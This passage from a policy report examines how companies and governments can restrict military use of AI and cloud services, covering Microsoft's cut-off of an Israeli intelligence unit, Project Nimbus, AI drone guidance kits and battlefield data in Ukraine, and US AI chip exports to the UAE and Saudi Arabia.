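Enforcing them was harder. After employees protested, the company reviewed its work for the ministry and announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of a breach or of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds.

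On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft had missed this. The journalists had spoken to 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained internal company documents. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, one of the articles, traced the project to a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Unit 8200 had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but now aimed to store "a million calls an hour". Three Israeli sources said the unit had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza, while others said the archive had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

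Microsoft denied knowing that the unit was storing such calls. On 15 August it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Microsoft does not open customers' content in this kind of inquiry, so the investigators could not examine the recordings and worked instead from the company's accounts, emails and other business records. These showed that the Defence Ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's story.

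On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had disabled some ministry subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services, because of the ban on mass surveillance. Microsoft did not accuse Israel of breaking the company's rules on AI and human oversight, and it kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had "information we could not access". His account is hard to reconcile with that of the Israeli military, which had denied in August that Microsoft was storing or processing any data for it.

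Unit 8200 had seven weeks between the first article and the cut-off to move its data. Up to 8,000 terabytes left the Dutch data centre soon after publication, possibly for Amazon's cloud, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data in advance and that the army's capabilities were undamaged. The officials had good reason to play down the loss, but one supplier can do little harm to a unit that can copy its archive and rent space elsewhere. One of +972 Magazine's sources thought it would have been cheaper for the unit to buy its own servers in the first place.

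Microsoft enforced its rule against a valuable customer, but there is no evidence that the surveillance stopped. In June 2026 the company announced stricter human rights checks on its contracts with security agencies worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to a Hebrew report on the news site ynet (Edelson 2026). Those measures might bring a breach to light sooner, but they would not prevent a customer from moving to another provider.

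### Project Nimbus: a contract without a switch

Israel had foreseen this problem. In 2021 its government signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Google and Amazon for cloud computing and AI services over an initial seven years. The Defence Ministry and the military are customers, and Israel's leading arms makers must also buy the services, according to *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services* (Biddle, 2024).

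The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* describes leaked Finance Ministry documents, which indicate that the contract bars the two companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. A company that suspended or restricted access would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may put any data it likes on the platforms and use any service, as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Officials wanted these terms because they feared that foreign courts, employees or shareholders might push the companies to cut Israel off. The two companies reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept these terms.

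Another clause covers foreign courts that demand Israeli data and forbid the company to disclose the demand. The company is supposed to warn Israel by sending it a small payment based on the telephone code of the court's country. An American demand (+1) would mean 1,000 shekels, and an Italian one (+39) 3,900. If even this would reveal too much, the company pays 100,000 shekels. Israeli officials noted that their requirements "might collide" with American law.

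Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations, and Google insisted that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. Israel's Finance Ministry called it baseless to suggest that Israel makes companies break the law. It confirmed that both companies are "bound by stringent contractual obligations" that protect Israel's vital interests, but would not publish the terms.

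If the leaked terms are accurate, the difference between the suppliers comes from their contracts, not their technology. Google and Amazon are technically able to close an account as quickly as Microsoft did, but they would have to pay for it. They have also built data centres inside Israel, where the government could try to keep the machines running. Intelligence sources said that Unit 8200 planned to move its archive to Amazon after Microsoft cut it off. A client can apparently escape one American company's use condition by moving to another that has agreed not to enforce its own.

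### Whether a company's switch is also the state's

Microsoft acted for its own reasons, under pressure from journalists, employees and a group of 60 investors. "Microsoft is not a government or a country," Smith wrote. Washington's policy was moving in the opposite direction. Earlier that year the Trump administration had released the heavy bombs, rescinded Biden's memorandum and approved billions of dollars in new arms sales to Israel.

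The American government has stronger means of restricting Unit 8200 than Microsoft had. Export law might not apply, because BIS has advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export. But the president can use emergency economic powers to sanction a foreign organisation, and the sanctions would bind Amazon and Google as well as Microsoft, regardless of the terms of their Israeli contracts. The unit would then have to use non-American suppliers or its own servers. Sanctioning part of a close ally's army would be an extraordinary step, though, and the reaction to one delayed bomb shipment suggests that Congress might oppose it.

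The U.S. government would also have to find out what the unit was doing. Microsoft billed the unit and ran the servers, but it learned about the phone calls from a newspaper. The government could demand data that cloud companies choose not to examine themselves, but the Nimbus contract reportedly requires Google and Amazon to warn Israel if it does.

Microsoft's decision may even have caused problems for the US government. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that the company's restrictions were complicating the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. He had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors were using as evidence.

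Berger suggests that American lawmakers could consider giving the federal government a voice in such decisions, but warns that this might restrict companies too hastily. Government involvement could also work against limits on use, because a government that supports the client might order a company to keep the service on. Berger expects that if companies cut off security agencies more often, the agencies may avoid relying on them, especially foreign ones. Israel has found it easier to keep using American clouds under a contract, agreed before moving any data, that forbids anyone from turning them off.

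## Ukraine: AI strike kits, shared intelligence and combat data

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has fought with weapons, money and intelligence from the United States and Europe. Donor governments have paid for some of the AI in Ukraine's drones, whereas Israel wrote its own targeting software. Donors have also placed firm limits on some of the weapons they supplied to Ukraine, but not on those that use AI.

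### 33,000 guidance kits from the Pentagon

In July 2025 Auterion (2025), a drone software company with offices in Virginia and Munich, announced a $50 million Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 "strike kits", at about $1,500 each. The contract was part of American security assistance, according to UNN's *Ukraine to receive tens of thousands of AI drone kits*.

Each kit contains a miniature computer called Skynode, with its own software, a camera and a radio module. The kit attaches to an ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching live video. Russian jamming can cut the link to the pilot, often in the last seconds before impact. With the kit, the drone can track a moving target from up to a kilometre away and finish the attack without the pilot.

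Rozouvan (2026), in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, explains that an operator chooses the target by marking it using the drone's camera, and the drone then locks on and flies itself in. Auterion therefore overstated the software's role when it described such drones as "autonomous weapons systems capable of AI-driven targeting". If jamming cuts the link after the target is marked, the operator presumably can't call the drone back.

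Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said all the kits would arrive by the end of 2025 and that the contract was ten times the size of the previous one, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*. The company's announcement promised only that shipments would start that year. There has been no public confirmation that it delivered all of them, but in July 2026 a company representative said about 40,000 units had already been deployed to Ukraine, according to Breaking Defense's *Auterion, Ukrainian drone-maker Skyfall to supply 50,000 FPVs* (2026). The 33,000 kits and an earlier batch a tenth that size would come to about 36,000, so most or all of the order had probably arrived.

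No conditions specific to the kits are public. The general American rules on supplied weapons, such as limiting their use to legitimate self-defence, would normally apply. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it binds the American armed forces, not a foreign army using American software.

Washington would struggle to enforce a condition once the kits were delivered. Auterion designed the kit to work without a radio link, which makes it hard to switch off remotely. The Pentagon could still refuse to pay for more kits or, if its contract allowed, stop Auterion from updating the software.

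### Germany's larger orders

A year later Auterion (2026) announced a bigger delivery, of 50,000 Shrike FPV drones made by the Ukrainian company Skyfall and fitted with a version of the same guidance system. The companies did not name the European NATO country that was paying, but Rozouvan's defence source and an earlier Reuters report both identified it as Germany. Chiu (2026), in *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine*, put the deal at €90 million, or €1,800 a drone. Deliveries began in July 2026 and were due to finish within months.

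Here too the operator picks the target, and the companies announced no conditions on use. Germany still has more control over these drones than the Pentagon has over its kits. The guidance system is installed in Germany, so the government could stop the drones before they left the country. Auterion also plans to add swarming, in which drones coordinate with one another, through a software update that needs no new hardware. Germany could ask Ukraine to accept rules on swarming before the update goes out.

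The update also shows how quickly a use condition could become outdated. A rule written for a drone that follows one operator's choice of target may make little sense for drones that divide targets among themselves, yet Ukraine could have both capabilities on the same airframes.

Germany is also paying for more than 5,000 long-range attack drones, which Auterion and its Ukrainian partner Airlogix are building near Munich. According to *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026), industry sources value the order at about €300 million, and the companies expect to complete it in mid-2027. Janes reported that the German defence ministry coordinates the deliveries. Germany could therefore release the drones in instalments, as the United States released aid to the Philippines, but it has not publicly made the deliveries conditional on Ukraine's actions.

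### Missiles, intelligence and satellite internet

No donor is known to have withheld support over Ukraine's use of AI. Suppliers have restricted other things that its army relied on, for different reasons:

| Restriction | Duration | What the supplier wanted |
|---|---|---|
| No American missiles or rockets fired into Russia | June 2022 to May 2024, and to November 2024 for the longest-range missiles; partly restored in 2025 | Limits on use, to avoid a wider war |
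| No American arms deliveries or intelligence | About a week in March 2025 | Movement in peace negotiations |
| No Starlink service around Crimea, and limits on using it to control drones | From 2022 and early 2023, with no announced end | Limits on use, to keep the company out of attacks |

When the Biden administration sent Ukraine HIMARS rocket launchers in June 2022, Ukraine promised not to fire them at Russian territory. The Pentagon also secretly modified the launchers so that they could not fire long-range missiles, The Wall Street Journal reported that December. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in early 2023 that most HIMARS strikes used coordinates provided or confirmed by American personnel. American officers therefore knew about most strikes in advance, and an American rocket landing in Russia would have been obvious.

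Ukraine kept to the limit while campaigning against it. In May 2024, after a Russian offensive near Kharkiv, Biden let Ukraine use American weapons against targets just across the border. That November, after North Korean troops had joined Russian forces in the Kursk region, he allowed strikes inside Russia with ATACMS, missiles with a range of up to 300 kilometres. The Trump administration then tightened the policy. According to an August 2025 report in The Wall Street Journal, a Pentagon review procedure had blocked ATACMS strikes on Russia for months. Ukraine announced a new ATACMS strike on Russia on 18 November 2025.

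This was real control over deployment, because Ukraine openly wanted to hit targets that Washington made it leave alone. But the rule was unusually easy to enforce because it followed a border, covered few launchers, and applied to missiles Ukraine could not get elsewhere. The United States could refuse permission for a strike without stopping the rest of its aid, so it gave up little by enforcing the rule. It also wanted to avoid a war with Russia, which was a stronger motive than a general concern about how an ally fights.

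The March 2025 pause was unrelated to how Ukraine used its weapons. On 28 February President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy argued in front of cameras at the White House. Trump stopped arms deliveries on 3 March, and on 5 March the CIA's director confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. The American company Maxar suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images provided through a US government program. Zelenskyy called the argument regrettable and said he was ready to negotiate. On 11 March Ukrainian officials accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed arms deliveries and intelligence sharing.

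Ukraine gave way within days, but it conceded little, because the ceasefire would take effect only if Russia agreed, and Russia did not. The threat worked less well when Washington demanded more. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Washington had threatened to cut intelligence and weapons again unless Ukraine accepted a 28-point peace plan that would have required it to surrender territory. Ukraine negotiated changes to the plan instead of signing it.

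The military effect of the March pause is hard to isolate. Russian troops retook Sudzha, the main town Ukraine held in the Kursk region, at about the time the pause ended, but they had been closing in on it beforehand. The pause also gave Ukraine and its European supporters a reason to find other sources of intelligence. In January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron claimed that France was providing two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. Even if that is accurate, it does not follow that France could replace the American satellites that detect missile launches.

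Elon Musk's company SpaceX imposed the third restriction. Much of Ukraine's army communicates through its satellite internet service, Starlink. In September 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their connection because Starlink did not cover the area. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to turn on the service. He refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a shutdown of existing service during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022, which SpaceX disputed. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to prevent Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

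Musk's refusal stopped one attack, but Ukrainian sea drones struck the fleet's base at Sevastopol on 29 October 2022. Ukraine kept using Starlink for almost everything else because it had no equivalent system. The US government had not publicly asked for Musk's restriction or for Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli intelligence unit. The Pentagon began paying for Starlink service in Ukraine in 2023 and could use that contract to influence the terms.

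SpaceX has also controlled who uses Starlink. In February 2026, after Russian forces had put smuggled terminals on attack drones, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry restricted service in Ukraine to registered terminals. This restriction was meant to prevent diversion, and it served Ukraine's interests.

### What Ukraine makes for itself

In March 2024 Ukraine was obeying an American restriction on firing American missiles into Russia. The Financial Times reported that Washington had also urged it to stop attacking Russian oil refineries with drones, for fear of higher oil prices and Russian retaliation, but Ukraine continued the attacks. Zelenskyy told The Washington Post that the drones were Ukraine's own, so nobody could forbid their use.

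The comparison is imperfect because Washington banned the missile strikes outright but seems only to have advised against the refinery attacks. It had little choice, because it could have punished Ukraine for those attacks only by withholding something else Ukraine needed to defend itself, which would have been disproportionate.

Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, according to its government. The Pentagon's 33,000 kits would equip 1.5 per cent of them. The kits make a drone more likely to hit its target, so losing them would weaken Ukraine's drone war but not stop it. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian airbases with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. The White House said that Trump had not known about the operation in advance.

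Ukraine still depends heavily on other countries, and its drones contain many Chinese parts. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that American intelligence had been helping Ukraine for months to plan long-range strikes on Russian energy sites, the kind of attack Washington had opposed a year and a half earlier. Ukraine's factories can make more weapons than its government can afford, and European countries pay for some of the difference. In 2024 Denmark began buying weapons for Ukraine directly from Ukrainian manufacturers. A donor that does this can decline to fund the next batch, but the factory needs no foreign export licence for the finished drone, and the donor has no chance to modify it before it reaches the army.

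### Combat data that the donors want

Ukraine has also collected battlefield data that its patrons cannot easily get elsewhere. Its defence ministry runs Avengers Labs, a platform for training AI models on about 5 million battlefield pictures in which people have labelled tanks, artillery, soldiers and drones. Most of the pictures come from DELTA, the software Ukraine's forces use to follow the battle. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, a detection system trained on this data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time.

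The government created the legal basis for sharing this data in a resolution of 12 March 2026 (summarised by the law firm Asters). In April Ukraine announced an agreement to give German partners access to data from DELTA and other systems (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Britain had already arranged in June 2025 to feed front-line data into its own drone production (Defence Industry Europe, *UK and Ukraine sign defence technology agreement to boost drone production*). In August 2026 it became the first foreign country to get an agreement on access to Avengers Labs. DroneXL (2026) noted that Washington had no data agreement with Ukraine, although the US Army secretary had conceded that his force could not match DELTA.

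In September the British defence ministry invited up to 12 companies to propose projects. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the companies can train models only inside Ukraine's secure system and cannot download the data. Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. RBC-Ukraine reported in *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform* that more than 30 Ukrainian companies already use the platform.

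Like a cloud operator, Ukraine can refuse an applicant or close an account. A British company that lost access would presumably keep the model it had already trained, since the arrangement would have little point otherwise. But models trained on last year's vehicles and camouflage get worse at recognising this year's, so the company would want to come back for newer data.

The entry rules that the Ukrainian ministry has publicised restrict who may use the data. Applicants must have no Russian owners or managers, no business in Russia or the occupied territories, and no sanctions against them. These rules guard against diversion, but Ukraine seems less concerned about what partners may do with their models. One of the first joint projects uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that will guard a British defence site against hostile intelligence gatherers and "protestors",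 according to the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026).

In return, Britain offered Ukraine help from its universities, researchers and technology companies. It had just agreed to let the missile maker MBDA release classified information about the British components of the SCALP long-range missile, though it did not describe this as an exchange for the data. In a joint declaration, the two countries looked forward to Ukraine becoming strong enough to send Britain military help if Britain were attacked.

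American companies want access to the war as well. Palantir, a data analysis company, has staff in Kyiv adapting its software for Ukrainian forces, who use it to plan operations. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) called Ukraine the company's largest testing ground for military AI. If Washington told Palantir to leave, the American supplier would lose experience it could not get in peacetime.

Ukraine could use its data as leverage over donors, but it has not publicly threatened to withhold data from one to get something in return. Britain and Germany were already among its firmest supporters before they had any access. The data may be affecting their policies less openly. The British ministry particularly wants technology that keeps working fully without communications or satellite navigation. A government that hopes to learn from Ukraine how to build such drones is in a weak position to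 demand that a Ukrainian operator stay in contact with every drone until it strikes.

### How far autonomy had gone by late 2026

*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reported that both armies were using AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide drones to impact, but that fully autonomous drones were not yet battling each other. McAuliffe, a weapons technology specialist, thought that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating within a few years. In October, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year.

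The Ukrainian ministry lists two common uses for models trained on the Avengers data. One is the final guidance that Auterion's kits provide. In the other, a commander assigns a drone to an area, where it detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". That phrase could mean sending a picture back for approval or attacking at once.

At least one Ukrainian team has reportedly let drones attack without human approval. Drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about ten quadcopters sent towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in about 2024, with no video or radio link to any operator. People who later flew other drones over the area found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Kokhanovskyy's account is the only evidence that fully autonomous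 weapons have killed soldiers.

UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government backs, also reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. But it says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how far the ban extends or what happens to a unit that ignores it. A donor that demanded human verification might only be asking Ukraine to keep its existing rule. The demand would give the donor some control if Ukraine later wanted to drop the rule, or if the donor got the rule enforced at the front.

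### Whether donors should require human control

McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will override human decisions about proportionate force and the risk to civilians. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and to restrict all others. Governments are still negotiating at the United Nations, and no binding treaty covers these weapons specifically. Donors could write limits into their supply contracts without waiting for a treaty, and they have a moral reason to do so because they share responsibility for what they fund.

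Ukraine's case for latitude starts with its fight for survival against an enemy that is automating its own drones. Requiring an operator to approve each strike at the last moment would also let Russia defeat the drone by jamming the link needed for approval. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, argued in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* that Ukraine had to beat Russia "in every technological cycle" and that the future of warfare belonged to autonomous systems.

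Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. He also expects any country facing an existential threat to use whatever means it has. If he is right about operators, a donor that insists on human approval would slow Ukraine down and protect few civilians. But Ukraine could not then cite its own verification rule as a reason for donors to relax.

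Donors could instead limit where autonomous drones may attack and what they may target. Before the United States supplied cluster munitions in July 2023, Ukraine promised in writing not to use them in Russia or in populated urban areas, to record where it fired them and to clear unexploded bomblets after the war. A similar agreement could restrict autonomous attacks to military vehicles in areas that civilians have left. Ukraine would lose less than under a general requirement for human approval, because its argument that it needs autonomy to survive is much stronger for drones hunting tanks along an emptied front line than for drones choosing people in a town. Investigators could check some of these terms at strike sites, although they might be unable to prove that a drone had chosen the target itself.

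The supplier could also build in some limits, as the Pentagon did with the HIMARS launchers. Auterion could write its software to lock on to vehicles but not people, and the donor could require that in the contract. But the limit would apply only to the drones the donor paid for. Ukraine has its own drones, programmers and combat data, so it could train a model without the restriction and install it in drones from its own factories.

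## AI chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Neither the United Arab Emirates (UAE) nor Saudi Arabia makes advanced AI chips, but both can afford to buy them in huge numbers. Since 2023 both have needed American licences to do so, because Washington feared that the chips would reach China. This gave the United States leverage, since both governments badly wanted the chips and could not easily get them elsewhere. American officials used that leverage to push out Chinese suppliers and bring in investment. They have not publicly used it to influence how either country's armed forces use AI.

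### G42 gives up Huawei

The main Emirati buyer is G42, an AI company founded in 2018. Its chairman and controlling shareholder, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 used equipment from Huawei and owned shares in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

In 2023 G42 held talks with BIS and agreed to reduce its presence in China or face possible penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides."

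G42 got its reward in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. By then G42 had removed its Huawei equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Lim's *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (2024) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the deal because it had pushed out Huawei.

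The two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which is a contract between private firms, drafted in consultation with both governments. Microsoft (2025) said that the agreement commits them to American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers. This is the closest that any published part of the Gulf deals comes to a binding rule on safety practice, but Microsoft does not explain in its summary what "responsible AI" requires.

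Washington could check fairly easily whether G42's data centres still contained Huawei equipment, but G42's Chinese shareholdings were harder to track. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that G42 sold these holdings, but that they ended up in a new investment vehicle that Tahnoon also controls. It also reports that TAMM, an Emirati government platform, still relied on cloud services from the Chinese company Tencent in 2025.

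### Chips in exchange for investment

In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries. Trump then toured the Gulf and announced an AI partnership with the UAE. Its centrepiece is a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. That could power 2.5 million of Nvidia's best chips at the time, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. The largest AI cluster in the world had about 200,000 chips at that point.

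Washington planned to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In return, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than twice its annual economic output. It also promised to build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as its own, according to a White House statement quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, and to protect American technology from diversion.

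The Commerce Department's official summary of the agreement, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a few paragraphs long. It mentions "robust US security standards" and efforts to deploy AI infrastructure responsibly, but defines neither.

Washington had at one point planned to approve only about 100,000 chips a year, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), which carried a Bloomberg report. Some American officials believed that the United States had got too little in return for the increase, particularly on China, and that the security conditions lacked detail.

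Washington then released the chips slowly. In September 2025 Microsoft received licences for the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in addition to the 21,500 it had accumulated in the UAE under Biden-era licences. In October Bloomberg reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of chips for American companies working in the UAE, including Oracle, but none for G42. Under the deal, the UAE was to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth of chips it received, and a US official said the licences had followed concrete Emirati plans to do so.

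On 19 November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Business Recorder valued 35,000 of these chips at about $1 billion. The department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to carry out its investment pledges. It also required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

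The department did not say what those requirements were. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that favours the exports, urged it to publish them. The institute estimated that a gigawatt of computing needs roughly 500,000 chips, so G42's allowance would supply about 7 per cent of one gigawatt, and the campus is planned for five gigawatts. The first batch of chips had arrived by May 2026, a year after Trump's visit.

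American officials had used a similar method in the Philippines, holding back each instalment until the client delivered something they could measure. The method seems to have worked, but the UAE may have given up very little, because its sovereign wealth funds were already looking for AI companies and data centres to invest in. The investment also gave Washington no say over how the Emirati government would use the chips.

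### What the July 2026 rule allows

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* sets out the rule that replaced most of these case-by-case decisions on 10 July 2026. BIS removed the UAE from two groups of countries that it watches for missile technology and for chemical and biological weapons, and added it to a group of favoured partners that includes South Korea and many European allies.

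Membership of that group usually gives a country access to Strategic Trade Authorization, an exemption that lets buyers receive many sensitive goods without individual licences if they meet certain conditions, such as record-keeping. For the UAE, BIS limited both this exemption and licence-free chips to a list of approved recipients:

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | Approval ends |
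|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces | Yes | Yes | No end date |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No end date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications "favorably" | No | Not applicable |
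| All other buyers, including state-owned companies and military contractors | No | No | Not applicable |

The armed forces therefore got better terms than G42. They can buy any number of chips, for any length of time, without asking BIS. The rule sets no terms on how they may use AI. It does not restrict targeting software, require a person to approve strikes or make the Defence Ministry report what it runs on the chips. It also does not require safety practices such as testing powerful models or protecting their weights from theft.

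BIS's general end-use rules still apply, but they would not normally affect software that picks targets for an ordinary air strike. The July rule also removed extra restrictions on exporting goods meant for Emirati rockets or drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres. BIS said the change would end restrictions on support for the UAE's drone programs, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

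BIS expects the new exemptions to save exporters about 50 licence applications a year. Each application gave American officials a chance to ask questions, refuse the licence or set terms.

Officials still have this opportunity with unlisted companies. A company can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers the company's compliance record. But an unlisted company might not need its own chips. Although the rule requires every end user of exported chips to be on the list, BIS does not treat remote access to cloud software as an export, so an Emirati arms maker could probably rent time on G42's chips without BIS's approval.

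The main remaining pressure is the deadline for G42 and Core42, which must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define that phrase. Bloomberg reported that by September 2026 G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. They were also considering a new company based in the United States, but had made no final decision.

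If G42 becomes American, Washington will gain legal authority over its owners but will probably lose the deadline, since the American companies on the list have none. BIS could still remove any name from the list. It issued the July rule without public consultation and put it into effect immediately, so a later administration could presumably reverse it just as quickly. A reversal would stop future deliveries to the Emirati armed forces, but they would keep the chips they already had.

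### What Washington received

BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, the UAE's position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, and the UAE's system for controlling sensitive exports. An American export control officer works with the local authorities in the UAE.

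The UAE had already provided or promised all of this, and it had its own reasons to help against Iran, which was firing missiles at Emirati territory. Rewarding past help may encourage more, but the rule does not make continued access depend on further help.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) could not identify what the United States had gained, finding no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. It acknowledged that American ownership of G42 would improve oversight. But approved buyers no longer had to accept the security conditions attached to earlier licences, which had also limited Chinese companies' remote access to data centres in the UAE.

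Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Emirati companies have a record of complying with American security requirements, but under the July rule they do so more from choice, or from fear of losing their place on the list, than because a licence requires it.

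Another explanation for the easy terms is personal profit. In January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Tahnoon agreed to pay about half a billion dollars for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business that Trump and his sons founded with the family of his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. *American National Security for Sale*, by the Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, lists ten later decisions that benefited the UAE and raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

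Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, rejected the suggestion at a hearing in February 2026. He said the UAE could have got the technology anyway, because the United States wants to export AI chips. As of September, nobody had made a finding of improper conduct. Even if the payment did not influence any decision, it could have weakened American leverage, because it may have led Emirati officials to think Trump was less likely to cut them off.

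### American companies as operators

The administration answered concerns about control mainly by saying that American companies would run most of the chips. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Commerce Department reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres. White House AI adviser David Sacks expected them to own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE.

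War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) argues for this arrangement. An American operator can audit accounts, control access to models and revoke a customer's privileges, which gives Washington "real veto power" when someone crosses a security line. The article acknowledges that this leverage is fragile and recommends adding human rights audits, rules on acceptable use and automatic cuts in computing power after a breach.

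The known conditions are narrower. For example, the licence for a data centre that Microsoft runs in the UAE restricted entry by staff from embargoed countries or blacklisted organisations. This helps prevent diversion, but an Emirati intelligence officer with an approved account could comply with it while using the service for almost anything. Microsoft's terms of service would then be the main protection, and the company did not discover that a customer in Israel was breaking them until journalists reported it.

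The July rule also made American operators easier to avoid. It reserves no share of the chips for them, whereas the 2025 plan gave them four-fifths. If Microsoft closed an Emirati army unit's account, the Defence Ministry could buy its own chips without an American licence, though it might have difficulty finding enough engineers to run them.

Gulf governments might also try to seize the chips on their territory, as Just Security suggested in 2025. American operators could lock their software and refuse maintenance, which might make the chips hard to use, but the American company would still have lost them.

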